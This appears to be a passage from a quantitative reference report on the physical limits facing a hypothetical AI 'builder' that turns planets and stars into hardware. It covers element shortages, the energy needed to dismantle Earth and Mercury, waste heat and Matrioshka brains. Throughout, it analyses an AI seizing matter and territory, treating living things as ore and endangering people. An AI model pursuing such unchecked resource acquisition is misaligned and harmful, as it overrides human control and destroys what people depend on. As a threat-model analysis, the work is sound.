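Bennett and colleagues find that matter could be a useful source of negentropy even if it has no fuel value and is at the same temperature as its surroundings. A builder could make it into a large, empty, insulated container, which would fill with background radiation at today's temperature. As the universe outside cooled, the radiation inside would stay warm, and the builder could run an engine on the temperature difference. The builder could also push disorder into the trapped radiation and recover the energy later, which would not be possible if the disorder went into the open sky.

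The builder could repeat this for as long as it could find more matter, so the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that is cold and inert. The same reason applies to any project that uses up negentropy, such as an AI's plan to build sculptures the size of galaxies.

The amounts are small, though. A container the size of the Earth would hold about 45 million joules of background radiation, roughly the energy in 1.3 liters of gasoline. Rock is a much better store. Warming a kilogram of it from 300 to 600 kelvin absorbs about 7 × 10²⁵ bits of disorder. But if a radiator weighs 5 kilograms per square meter, as Turyshev assumes, each kilogram of it sheds that much in less than 40 minutes at 300 kelvin and can keep going. If the builder could fuse a kilogram of hydrogen and radiate the heat at 300 kelvin, the energy would power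 about three billion times as many erasures as the rock could absorb (all calculated for this reference).

A builder in a hurry would hardly ever want matter just to store disorder, because the same atoms would be much more useful as radiators, processors or fuel. Only a builder that cared about its total computation over cosmic time would have a reason to store heat in rock, and for that builder an extra kilogram might always have some value.

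A builder that chose to wait would be no safer for people. Sandberg and colleagues expect a sleeping civilization to take control of its territory first and leave machines on guard, so that nobody else uses up the resources. Bennett and colleagues expect a civilization to start computing immediately and keep collecting matter. On either view, the builder would take the matter early.

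## Which chemical elements would the hardware need, and are there enough?

Some of the elements in today's computers are very rare. A builder that kept copying today's servers would probably run out of tin after turning about one part in 80,000 of the Earth into hardware. A machine on the ground would overheat long before it reached that size, so shortages would matter mainly to a builder with most of its hardware in space. Even there, common elements could replace most of the rare ones.

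### What the Earth is made of

*The Elemental Abundances (with Uncertainties) of the Most Earth-like Planet* (Wang, Lineweaver and Ireland, 2017) combines published estimates for the core, which is 32.5% of Earth's mass, with others for the mantle and crust. Nobody has sampled the core, so researchers infer its composition from earthquake waves, meteorites and laboratory experiments. The table gives the paper's figures for the core and the whole Earth, and crust figures from Freitas and standard handbooks. All are shares by mass, and ppm means parts per million.

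| Element | Crust | Core | Whole Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 5.6% | 83% | 31.2% |
| Oxygen | 46.6% | 2.7% | 30.8% |
| Silicon | 27.7% | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Magnesium | 2.3% | 0.06% | 15.1% |
| Nickel | 0.008% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Calcium | 4.2% | – | 1.7% |
| Aluminum | 8.1% | – | 1.5% |
| Sulfur | 0.05% | 1.8% | 0.61% |
| Carbon | 0.03% | 0.79% | 0.26% |
| Copper | 60 ppm | 154 ppm | 69 ppm |
| Nitrogen | 46 ppm | 93 ppm | 32 ppm |
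| Gallium | 19 ppm | 4.9 ppm | 4.5 ppm |
| Arsenic | 1.8 ppm | 4.9 ppm | 1.6 ppm |
| Tin | 2 ppm | 0.49 ppm | 0.24 ppm |
| Gold | 0.004 ppm | 0.48 ppm | 0.16 ppm |
| Tantalum | 2 ppm | 0.008 ppm | 0.03 ppm |

Iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium make up 93% of the planet. The core contains about two thirds of the tin, three quarters of the copper and nearly all of the carbon.

If an element makes up a fraction a of the Earth and a fraction h of the hardware, there is enough of it to turn a/h of the Earth into hardware. The element with the smallest a/h runs out first.

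### Today's servers

Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, measured the elements in an Nvidia A100, an AI processor released in 2020. About 90% of its mass was heavy metals, and the most abundant elements were copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper about Portuguese language models, uses these measurements to estimate the materials behind its own training runs. Copper has the largest share, mainly because of the heat sink. The estimate covers only the metal in the finished processors, not material lost in mining and manufacturing.

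Other studies weight each element by its scarcity. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) finds that, by that measure, the heat sink and circuit board cause nearly all of an A100 card's metal depletion. For a whole server, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) finds that the power supplies cause most of the depletion, followed by the memory and then the GPUs. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, warns that there is little data on the materials in AI data centers.

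If we assume that a server is half copper and 2% tin, which fits the ranking for the A100, copper would run out when 0.0069%/0.5, or 0.014%, of the Earth had become servers. Tin would run out much sooner, at 0.000024%/0.02, or 0.0012%, which is 7 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of servers. The exact shares hardly affect which metal runs out first. The Earth has about 290 times as much copper as tin, so tin would run out first if servers contained more than 0.35% as much tin as copper (all calculated for this reference). Tantalum, which some capacitors contain, is eight times rarer than tin and would run out even sooner if servers contained more than an eighth as much tantalum as tin.

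The chips would not cause a shortage of silicon or of dopants, the traces of boron, phosphorus or arsenic that control how silicon conducts. A typical wafer has about 10¹⁵ boron atoms per cubic centimeter, among 5 × 10²² silicon atoms. Doping all the silicon in the Earth to this level would use less than 1% of the planet's boron (calculated for this reference). Transistors need much heavier doping, but only in a very thin layer.

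### Copper, aluminum and digging

By Turyshev's figures, the packaging, cold plates and local wiring for a megawatt of chips weigh 3 to 12 tonnes. If half of that is copper, a machine using 2.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, enough to trigger a runaway greenhouse effect, would need up to 170 billion tonnes of copper. Known reserves are about a billion tonnes. To get the rest from ordinary rock, the builder might have to dig up all the land on Earth to a depth of seven meters (calculated for this reference).

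Using aluminum would avoid nearly all of this digging. Weight for weight, it conducts heat and electricity about twice as well as copper, and the crust contains over a thousand times as much of it. The builder could get enough from a layer of rock less than three millimeters deep (calculated for this reference). So a copper shortage could seriously harm people without slowing the machine much, unless the builder found it easier to redesign the hardware to use aluminum than to dig for copper.

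At Turyshev's figure of 31 tonnes per megawatt, the Earth contains enough aluminum to make 300-kelvin radiators for a 3 × 10²⁴-watt machine in space. The packaging and wiring would weigh less than the radiators, but the copper for them would run out first, at between 7 × 10²² and 3 × 10²³ watts, which is less than a thousandth of the Sun's output (calculated for this reference).

### Machines made of carbon

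Eric Drexler, who popularized the idea of molecular machines, designed parts with diamond-like frameworks. Nobody has built any of them, and molecular technology has mostly developed in other directions. Freitas lists the elements in three of the designs. The table, calculated for this reference, shows how much of the Earth could be turned into each part before carbon or nitrogen ran out.

| Part | Main elements | Limit from carbon | Limit from nitrogen |
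|---|---|---|---|
| Fine motion controller | 58% carbon, 25% nitrogen | 0.46% | 0.013% |
| Differential gear | 53% silicon, 20% carbon, 6% nitrogen | 1.3% | 0.05% |
| Neon gas pump | 52% silicon, 25% carbon, 4% nitrogen | 1.1% | 0.09% |

Nitrogen would run out first in all three designs, even though they are usually described as carbon machines. Nitrogen makes up 0.0032% of the planet and 25.2% of the controller, so the controller could use at most 0.013% of the planet. The real limit could be lower, because most of the planet's nitrogen is assumed to be in the core. *When the core ate the atmosphere* (2026) assumes that the core has practically none, which would make the planet's total about 17 times smaller.

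The easiest nitrogen to collect is in the air, which holds about 4 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of it. That would be enough for 1.6 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of controllers, which would also use up most of the carbon in the crust (calculated for this reference).

Freitas instead finds that sulfur would be the element in shortest supply for small machines that copy themselves at the Earth's surface, because both rock and living things contain so little of it. Gathering enough could make copying take up to 41 times as long. The sulfur shortage limits how fast the machines multiply, while the total stock of nitrogen limits how many there can eventually be.

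Drexler did not choose these recipes to minimize nitrogen use, and a machine made of nearly pure diamond would need hardly any nitrogen. The limit would then be the Earth's carbon, which makes up about 0.26% of the planet's mass.

### Where the carbon is

The table starts with Freitas's inventory of carbon near the surface. The figure for air replaces his, because he treated carbon dioxide's share by volume as a share by mass, and the level has risen since 2000. The last two rows use concentrations from *Core-mantle partitioning and the bulk Earth abundances of hydrogen and carbon* (Tsutsumi, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025), converted here to kilograms.

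| Location | Carbon (kg) |
|---|---|
| Air | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Living things | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Methane under the seabed | 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Coal | 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Dissolved in the oceans | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Crust, mostly as carbonate rock | about 10¹⁹ |
| Mantle and crust together | 5 to 9 × 10²⁰ |
| Core | 4 × 10²¹ to 2.7 × 10²² |

Most of the Earth's carbon probably sank into the core while the planet was forming. To find out how much, Tsutsumi and colleagues squeezed samples of iron and rock to between 330,000 and 550,000 atmospheres and melted them at 3,630 to 4,760 kelvin. They found that carbon was 14 to 369 times as concentrated in the liquid metal as in the molten rock, depending on the conditions. From these ratios, the amount of carbon now in the mantle and several models of how the planet grew, they calculated that carbon makes up 0.19% to 1.37% of the core.

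Two earlier studies of the same kind got only 0.1% to 0.2%, using different ratios and growth models. Earthquake waves give another check, because carbon changes the speed of sound in molten iron. *Earth's carbon deficit caused by early loss through irreversible sublimation* (2021) uses earthquake data and the properties of iron-carbon alloys to derive an upper bound of 1.0% ± 0.6%. Estimates for the whole Earth collected in *Carbon Depletion in the Early Solar System* (2023) range from 0.037% to an upper bound of 0.4% ± 0.2%.

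The maximum mass of diamond hardware that could be made from the Earth is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 16, from 2 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²² kilograms (calculated for this reference). This uncertainty matters only to a builder that can reach the core, 2,900 kilometers down. Without the core's carbon, a builder could turn only about 0.01% of the planet into diamond.

### Living things as ore

Based on figures from Tsutsumi and colleagues, living things contain between one part in 24 million and one part in 4 million of the Earth's carbon. The crust alone contains about 9,000 times as much carbon as living things do (calculated for this reference).

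Even so, Freitas expects self-copying machines made of carbon to use living things as "a valuable ore". Living matter is about 23% carbon, compared with 0.03% for average crust, and it is already at the surface. It could also power the machines, whereas rock contains very little energy they could use. An average square meter of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter, which would release around 10⁸ joules, at least ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls there in a day.

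The comparison with average crust exaggerates the advantage. Carbon in rock is mostly concentrated in carbonates, and pure limestone is 12% carbon, about half as much as living matter. Extracting carbon from limestone takes roughly 48 megajoules per kilogram of carbon (calculated for this reference). That energy requirement would be a serious obstacle for a tiny machine without a power supply, but a builder with fusion plants could supply it easily.

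So living things would be most attractive early on, when the builder was short of power and in a hurry. They could also supply a useful amount of material then. If parts wore out as fast as today's chips do, a machine on Earth that gave off 10¹⁵ watts would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of hardware. The carbon in living things could provide nearly two thirds of that, but so could about 0.01% of the carbon in the crust (calculated for this reference).

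Carbon dioxide in the air is another early source of carbon. Freitas calculates that a floating machine one micrometer in radius would need about three and a half hours to gather enough carbon to copy itself. Solar-powered machines of this size would use only about 0.2% of the air's carbon before they blocked enough sunlight to end their exponential growth.

### Using many materials at once

A builder could stretch its supplies by making different parts of the machine from different materials. Robert Bradbury suggested this for the nested shells of a Matrioshka brain in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a 1999 mailing-list message. Each shell would orbit as close to the star as its material could withstand, with heat-resistant materials such as titanium carbide near the star and more delicate ones farther out. This would use more of the solar system's matter and keep the shells close together,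 which shortens signal delays between them. Bradbury suspected that some layers would run short of an element, for example those made of the semiconductor gallium arsenide.

The table shows how much of the Earth could be turned into each of six materials that Bradbury mentions. The figures were calculated for this report from the element abundances given by Wang and colleagues.

| Material | Scarcest element | Largest share of the Earth's mass |
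|---|---|---|
| Silicon | silicon | 16% |
| Sapphire (aluminum oxide) | aluminum | 2.9% |
| Silicon carbide | carbon | 0.9% |
| Diamond | carbon | 0.26% |
| Titanium carbide | titanium | 0.1% |
| Gallium arsenide | arsenic | 0.0003% |

Bradbury was right about gallium arsenide, although arsenic would run out before gallium. The shares can't be added up, because silicon carbide uses the same carbon as diamond and the same silicon as pure silicon. Even with this overlap, silicon accounts for most of the total. Iron, magnesium and oxygen aren't in the table, but they could be used for structure, radiators and insulation.

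A builder that could make everything from common elements could use almost the whole planet. Freitas considers self-copying machines made of silicon, aluminum, iron, titanium and oxygen, which could grow on bare rock. Their growth would depend on energy. If they covered all the land and turned 30% of the visible sunlight into useful power, they would take about 2.6 years to convert the top centimeter of land into more machines.

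It is hard to say how much performance a builder would lose by using common elements. Aluminum wiring works well, and manufacturers already join some chips without solder, a method that would save tin. Replacing a rare element in a transistor or a molecular bearing may be much harder. But if hardware needed only one part per million of tantalum, the Earth's supply would be enough to turn 3% of the planet into hardware (calculated for this reference).

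Recycling would help less than substitution, because it doesn't increase the amount of hardware that can exist at one time. A machine meant to last would still need it. If a builder remade the machine's parts every 11 years and lost 1% of the tin each time, half of the tin would be gone in about 760 years (calculated for this reference).

### Other planets and the Sun

Mercury is about 70% iron and 30% rock, according to *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021). Nearly all of the iron is in the core, while the crust is 29% silicon, 7% aluminum and only 1% iron. Mercury would therefore be a good source of silicon for solar cells and aluminum for conductors from the start, and of iron for structure once the builder had dug through the rock. Smith prefers Mars because it is cooler and easier to reach from Earth, but these advantages would matter less to a builder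 that already had factories on Mercury.

Carbon-rich asteroids contain up to about 3.5% carbon, but all the asteroids in the main belt together weigh only 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms. Even if they were all this rich, they would provide only about 8 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of carbon. Venus's atmosphere, which is mostly carbon dioxide, contains about 1.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms of carbon. It also contains nearly three times as much nitrogen as the Earth's atmosphere, and a builder could collect both elements without mining rock. Either source would provide more carbon than the Earth's crust contains, but far less than the Earth's core does (all calculated for this reference).

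The giant planets are mostly hydrogen and helium, with proportionally little metal or rock. Smith rules them out partly for this reason, but they are so large that even a small share of another element is an enormous amount. Carbon makes up about 1% of the mass of Jupiter's atmosphere. If the rest of the planet is similar, Jupiter contains about 2 × 10²⁵ kilograms of carbon, three times the mass of the Earth (calculated for this reference).

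Carbon makes up about 0.24% of the Sun's mass, or roughly 800 Earth masses, and the Sun has three and a half times as much carbon as silicon (calculated for this reference). The Earth, by contrast, has 60 times as much silicon as carbon, probably because the dust that formed it lost most of its carbon as gas while the solar system was young.

*On Eating the Sun*, an essay that predicts an advanced AI will take the Sun apart, relies on the speed limit for Lloyd's laptop. That limit depends on the machine's mass and not on what it is made of, so it is the same for a kilogram of hydrogen as for a kilogram of silicon, and the essay's argument doesn't require particular elements. But a builder who needed solid hardware could use over 98% of the Sun only as fuel or as raw material for making other elements.

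### Making elements from other elements

Nuclear reactions can turn one element into another, so no shortage is strictly permanent, but they involve about a million times more energy than chemical reactions. Splitting oxygen into carbon and helium takes at least 5.8 × 10¹³ joules for each kilogram of carbon. Even with perfect efficiency, the energy from all the deuterium in the oceans would produce only 2.7 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of carbon, less than 3% of the amount already in the crust (calculated for this reference).

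Making rare metals would take neutrons as well as energy. When nickel-62 absorbs a neutron, it becomes nickel-63, which decays into copper with a half-life of about a century. Deuterium fusion releases one neutron for every three deuterium nuclei consumed. If all the deuterium in the oceans were fused and every neutron made a copper atom, the process would produce about 5 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of copper, or 40% of the amount in the continental crust (calculated for this reference). A builder on Earth would do better to extract copper from rock or use aluminum instead.

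Fusing hydrogen and helium from the Sun or Jupiter into carbon, oxygen or silicon would release energy. Fusing helium into carbon releases about 5.9 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram. If builders could make this reaction work outside a star, they could produce as much carbon as they wanted, but they would have to get rid of the heat. Making an Earth's mass of carbon from helium would release as much energy as the Sun gives off in 29,000 years (calculated for this reference).

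## How much energy does it take to dismantle a planet?

Taking the Earth apart completely would require at least 2.5 × 10³² joules, about as much as the Sun gives off in a week. A builder might do it to reach the metals and carbon in the core. Solar collectors around the Sun could supply the energy, but waste heat could make the work take hundreds of thousands of years. Asteroids and Mercury would be much easier to take apart.

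### Peeling a planet shell by shell

The gravitational binding energy of a body is the least energy needed to move all its matter infinitely far apart against its own gravity. Imagine peeling a sphere of uniform density ρ one thin shell at a time. When the sphere has shrunk to radius r, its mass is m = (4/3)πρr³. The next shell has thickness dr and mass 4πr²ρ dr, and moving it infinitely far away takes Gm/r joules per kilogram. Removing the shell therefore takes

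dU = (16/3)π²Gρ²r⁴ dr.

Adding up all the shells out to the full radius R gives U = (16/15)π²Gρ²R⁵. In terms of the total mass M, this is

U = 3GM²/5R.

For the Earth, the formula gives 2.24 × 10³² joules. The real figure is about 2.49 × 10³² joules, because the dense core holds the rest of the planet more tightly. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) gives the same order of magnitude. Lifting the first kilogram off the surface takes 63 megajoules, but gravity weakens as the planet shrinks, so the average is 42 megajoules per kilogram, slightly less than the energy in a kilogram of gasoline.

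The table compares five bodies. Psyche is the largest known metallic asteroid, according to *Large Craters Offer Clues to the Origin of Asteroid 16 Psyche* (Chadwick, 2026). Eos lists Psyche as about 226 kilometers across, with a density of 3,400 to 4,100 kilograms per cubic meter. The planets' masses and diameters come from a University of Rochester table. The other figures were calculated for this reference, assuming uniform density for every body except the Earth.

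| Body | Binding energy | Per kilogram | Time at the Sun's whole output | Time at the sunlight the body receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psyche | 1.8 × 10²³ J | 8 kJ | 0.5 milliseconds | 900 years |
| Ceres | 7.5 × 10²⁵ J | 80 kJ | 0.2 seconds | 19,000 years |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 5.4 MJ | 78 minutes | 340,000 years |
| Earth | 2.5 × 10³² J | 42 MJ | 7.5 days | 45 million years |
| Jupiter | 2.0 × 10³⁶ J | 1,100 MJ | 170 years | 80 billion years |

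The sunlight falling on a body is a poor source of energy for dismantling it, because binding energy grows with the fifth power of the radius and the sunlight only with the square. Dismantling a whole planet would require collectors spread over a much larger area than the planet's disk.

Published figures for Jupiter are higher than the 170 years in the table. Freeman Dyson estimated in 1960 that disassembling and rearranging a planet of Jupiter's size would take 800 years of the Sun's output, according to Carrigan (2008) in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) says less than 1,000 years. Accounting for Jupiter's denser center would raise the table's figure only to about 210 years. Eight hundred years of sunlight is almost exactly 10³⁷ joules, so Dyson probably rounded to the nearest power of ten (calculated for this reference).

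### Could the Earth's own fuel pay for it?

Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans holds a sixteenth of the energy needed to unbind the Earth. Adding all the uranium and thorium in the continental crust would raise the share to a ninth. The ordinary hydrogen in the oceans could supply 400 times the energy needed, but nobody knows how to design a reactor to burn it.

The deuterium alone would still be enough fuel to lift about 4% of the planet into space, or 12 times the mass of the continental crust (calculated for this report, assuming perfect efficiency).

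### How quickly a collector pays for itself

A builder could also turn each kilogram it removed into a solar collector and use the power to remove more. The speed of this process depends partly on how long a collector takes to generate as much energy as went into it.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance from the Sun is 9,083 watts per square meter, according to *Planetary Fact Sheets*, nearly seven times as strong as at the Earth's. If a collector weighs 3.92 kilograms per square meter and turns a third of the sunlight into useful power, each kilogram produces about 770 watts there. A kilogram of collector made from Mercury's material would take about two hours to produce the energy used to lift that material off the planet.

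Making the collector takes more energy than lifting it. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) puts simple aluminum production at 80 megajoules of electricity per kilogram. Material from elsewhere also has to change orbit. The standard route that takes the least energy uses two pushes, one to send the material toward Mercury's orbit and one to keep it there. A push that changes the speed by v takes at least v²/2 joules per kilogram. The table, calculated for this reference, assumes perfectly efficient pushes and ignores the tilt of the orbits.

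| Source | Freeing a kilogram | Changing its orbit | Making the collector | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 5.4 MJ | almost nothing | 80 MJ | 1.3 days |
| Earth | 42 MJ | 75 MJ | 80 MJ | 2.9 days |
| Ceres | 0.08 MJ | 162 MJ | 80 MJ | 3.6 days |
| Psyche | 0.008 MJ | 164 MJ | 80 MJ | 3.7 days |
| Jupiter | 1,100 MJ | 186 MJ | 80 MJ | 20 days |

An asteroid's own gravity hardly matters, and nearly all the energy goes into changing its orbit and processing the material. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki, 2016) makes the same comparison for the asteroid Psyche. Unbinding it would take less than a millisecond of the Sun's output, but changing the orbital energy of its material would take a few seconds' worth. A builder could leave the collectors in the asteroid belt, but sunlight there is more than 50 times weaker than at Mercury, and the collectors would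 need about two months to collect the energy used to build them.

The Earth's gravity would do little to stop a builder that already had plenty of collectors from dismantling it. A kilogram of the Earth, made into collectors, would recover the energy used on it only a day and a half later than a kilogram of Mercury, and slightly sooner than a kilogram from the asteroid belt. Even material from Jupiter would do so within three weeks, although very little of Jupiter is suitable for making collectors.

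### Taking Mercury apart in 31 years

Carrigan notes that a builder would have very little power at first, and expects a Dyson swarm to take much longer than 1,000 years to build. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that it could be far quicker if each new collector helped to build the next ones. They need the swarm to launch probes that would spread life to other galaxies. The plan to dismantle Mercury draws on unpublished work by Robert Bradbury.

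They would turn half of Mercury's mass into reflective collectors at about its present distance from the Sun. Spread over a full sphere, this comes to 3.92 kilograms per square meter, or half a millimeter of iron. Robots would do all the work. The timetable rests on five assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors arrives back at Mercury as usable power.
2. The first power comes from one square kilometer of solar panels on the surface.
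3. A tenth of the power propels material into space, with devices such as electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
4. Turning material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The panels would deliver about three gigawatts, as much as a few large power plants. Power would rise in five-year steps at first, as each batch of collectors came into use, and growth would gradually become smooth and exponential. Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

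Processing time limits the pace of this plan more than energy does. On these assumptions, a collector takes under three days to collect as much energy as was used to make it, but new collectors take five years to come online. In the rest of those five years, it supplies enough energy to make nearly 700 more. If processing took six months instead, the plan would take about six years under the same growth model (calculated for this reference, ignoring heat).

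Armstrong and Sandberg say their assumptions are approximations. Collectors would get harder to place as the space around the Sun filled up, and more of the early material would go to waste because the surface has less iron than the core. They also ask how a builder would cool the core, or whether its heat could help power the work.

The plan depends heavily on machines that can build more machines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines will eventually be able to do anything a person can, and they cite a 1980 NASA design for a self-copying lunar factory. Nobody has built a self-copying factory, and Shubov thinks it may need technology that is centuries away. Shubov instead proposes a factory that makes nearly all of its own parts but gets its most complicated machines from Earth, with people guiding it. The AI assumed in this report might have more trouble replacing the supply of complicated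 machines than replacing the people.

### Hotter than the Sun

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, raises the more serious objection that the launch equipment would melt. The plan needs ten times Mercury's binding energy, or 1.8 × 10³¹ joules. If nearly all of it arrived in the last four years, the average power would be 1.4 × 10²³ watts. Mirrors alone couldn't deliver that, because the light would have to be 30 times brighter than the Sun's surface, and focused sunlight can't be brighter than its source. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this limit by converting the sunlight into useful power before beaming it to the planet.

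The heat is harder to avoid, because if 90% of the power turned into heat on the ground, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Processing the material in orbit would help, but even if the heat released on the planet only equaled the useful work, the surface would be at about 7,600 kelvin, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000 kelvin. Both surface temperatures for Mercury were calculated for this reference.

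The planet couldn't store the heat either. If losses equaled the useful work, they would produce enough heat to warm all of Mercury by about 11,000 kelvin (calculated for this reference, assuming a heat capacity of 500 joules per kilogram per kelvin). Heat also moves through rock too slowly to reach most of the planet's interior.

Thequantummilkman concludes that dismantling Mercury would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years, depending on how hot the machines could run. This conclusion seems right for any method that releases much of its waste heat on the ground.

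### How long heat would make it take

Suppose again that each joule of useful work releases another joule of heat on the planet. The surface's temperature limits how fast it can radiate this heat, and therefore how fast the builder can remove material.

If the Earth kept its full surface area throughout, the work would take about 18 million years at 373 kelvin and 270,000 years at 1,000 kelvin. But the planet would lose radiating area as it shrank. Dividing the energy for each shell by the power that the remaining surface can radiate, and adding up the shells, gives

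t = 4πGρ²R³/(9σT⁴)

for a uniform sphere that absorbs no sunlight. This is 5/3 as long as the simpler calculation gives. The table, calculated for this reference, uses the longer times and leaves room for the sunlight each body absorbs.

| Body | Surface at 373 K | Surface at 1,000 K |
|---|---|---|
| Psyche | about 60 years | 1 year |
| Ceres | 1,400 years | 25 years |
| Mercury | impossible without shade | 23,000 years |
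| Earth | 30 million years | 450,000 years |

Mercury has no entry at 373 kelvin because sunlight alone keeps it hotter than that on average. The Earth's figure at 373 kelvin assumes a dry planet. Until the builder removed the oceans, steam from them would trap much more of the heat.

For bodies of the same density and temperature, the time needed to dismantle one grows with the cube of its radius, so a builder could take apart many small bodies at once far sooner than one large one. Thequantummilkman suggests moving on to the asteroids when Mercury gets too hot, or even starting with them, but the whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

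### Doing the work from orbit

The times in the table depend on how much heat the work releases on the ground. If 99% of that heat were released in orbit, where a builder can add radiators, dismantling the Earth with its surface at 1,000 kelvin would take 4,500 years instead of 450,000 (calculated for this reference).

One of thequantummilkman's ideas is a "sky scoop". A launcher on the ground throws rock a few hundred meters up, and a heavy metal satellite catches it while flying past at close to escape speed. The satellite slows down slightly as it carries the rock away, and another spacecraft pushes the satellite back up to speed. About half of the energy becomes heat, but nearly all of it is in the satellite.

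The scoop would have to be much heavier than its load, because the impact releases about 9 megajoules for each kilogram caught at Mercury and 63 at the Earth. An iron scoop that could warm by at most 500 kelvin per catch would have to weigh about 40 times as much as its load at Mercury and 280 times as much at the Earth (calculated for this reference). It would also have to survive the impact. At the Earth, the builder would first have to remove the atmosphere or lift the rock above it, because a satellite flying that low would burn up.

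Another option is to hold up a network of heat exchangers around the planet on orbital rings, which are fast-moving bands of material that could support platforms without the platforms having to orbit. The heat exchangers would give the planet more area to radiate from, but nobody has built an orbital ring, and thequantummilkman isn't sure how much energy it would take to keep the rings stable.

### Does the builder need a whole planet?

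Heat is much less of a problem if the builder removes only part of a planet. Removing a small fraction α of the mass of a planet with uniform density requires about (5/3)α of its binding energy, and the builder can stop once it has enough collectors.

Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely collector is a film about a thousandth of a millimeter thick on a network of struts. Enough iron film to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms without the struts, which is a tenth of a percent of Mercury's mass or about a third of Ceres's. With the planet's surface at 1,000 kelvin and half the energy lost, lifting that mass from Mercury would take about 23 years. Lifting it from the Earth would take about as long, because the Earth's larger surface makes up for its stronger gravity, and would remove the equivalent of a layer of rock 230 meters thick from the whole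 Earth (all calculated for this reference).

Lacki proposes something even lighter, a cloud of tiny wire antennas. About 10¹⁹ kilograms of metal would block infrared light at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and twice that would block visible light as well. Lacki compares the smaller amount to the mass of the asteroid Psyche and thinks people could build such a cloud within a few centuries.

A swarm this light would blow away unless something held it in place. Sunlight pushes on whatever absorbs it, and the push is stronger than the Sun's gravity for a collector lighter than about 0.8 grams per square meter. Lacki's cloud would weigh only about a tenth of that per square meter. A swarm just heavy enough to stay put at Mercury's distance would weigh about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, or 1.4 times as much as Psyche (calculated for this reference). Lacki's main point still holds, since a few asteroids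 contain enough mass to capture all of the Sun's light.

### Which bodies would go first?

If only the energy needed to overcome gravity mattered, a builder would start with small asteroids, then take Ceres, the Moon, Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth, and leave the giant planets until last. Overcoming gravity takes an average of 1.7 megajoules per kilogram at the Moon, 7.6 at Mars and 32 at Venus (calculated for this reference).

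Mercury is the best source of material when the energy for changing orbits is included, at least for collectors that will stay near the Sun. The asteroids would still be the best source for hardware that could stay in the belt. Smith rules out the Earth because of its gravity and atmosphere, and because, by Smith's estimate, building a swarm that met present human energy needs would lower all the land by 2.9 meters. That estimate is wrong. With the paper's own figures for area and thickness, the land would drop by less than a thousandth of a millimeter (calculated for this reference).

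A builder might well start with the Earth, though, for reasons other than energy. Its first factories, power plants and chip plants would presumably be here, and rock next to them would be more useful at first than rock on another planet. Getting to Mercury is also difficult and takes years, which a builder in a hurry might want to avoid. According to Smith, a spacecraft needs to change speed by 12.6 kilometers per second to enter orbit there, compared with 2.8 at Mars. BepiColombo, which launched in 2018, relied on nine planetary flybys to reach Mercury.

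The Moon is the Earth's strongest competitor as a source of bulk material. A spacecraft can reach it in a few days, and lifting a kilogram from its surface takes about 2.8 megajoules, compared with 63 from the Earth's surface (calculated for this reference). Once a builder had factories on the Moon that could copy themselves, it would have little reason to launch bulk material from the Earth. Until then, it would depend on the Earth for equipment, and each launch and new factory there would add to the heat people had to live with.

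## With a whole star's light available, is more matter still useful?

Half of Mercury, made into thin collectors, could surround the Sun and catch nearly all of its light. Matter beyond that couldn't bring in more sunlight, but a builder could use it for radiators, processors or memory. Adding half of the Earth would roughly double the throughput of a machine that erased bits at the Landauer limit. A reversible machine could do more than four times as much computing as before, and there would be room for 19 times as much memory.

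### From swarm to Matrioshka brain

Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that a growing civilization might surround its star with an artificial biosphere. *Dyson Spheres* quotes his reply that he meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, and that the solid shell many people pictured would be "mechanically impossible". A shell also wouldn't stay centered on the Sun. The Sun's pulls on the different parts of a uniform shell cancel out wherever the Sun is inside it, so nothing would stop a drifting shell from hitting the Sun.

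A swarm would also need constant steering. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) cites calculations that collisions could destroy an unsteered swarm within a few orbits. Small collectors could steer without fuel, using the pressure of sunlight and of their own waste heat.

Bradbury's Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a set of swarms of computers, one inside another. The innermost swarm runs on sunlight, and each of the others runs on waste heat from the one inside it. The outermost is almost as cold as the background radiation. In the 1999 exchange *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Wei Dai objected that the computers would pollute each other with waste heat. Bradbury replied that each layer would radiate only outward, so its heat would power the next layer.

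### Size sets the temperature

In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), the astronomer Jason Wright calculated how much computing these designs allow. A swarm around a star can't store the star's output for long without melting or flying apart, so it has to radiate everything it absorbs. Heat radiated inward only lands on the star or another part of the swarm, so Wright counts only the outward-facing surface as cooling area.

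If the swarm has radius R and temperature T, it radiates 4πR²σT⁴. The star, with radius R∗ and surface temperature T∗, radiates 4πR∗²σT∗⁴. These have to be equal, which gives

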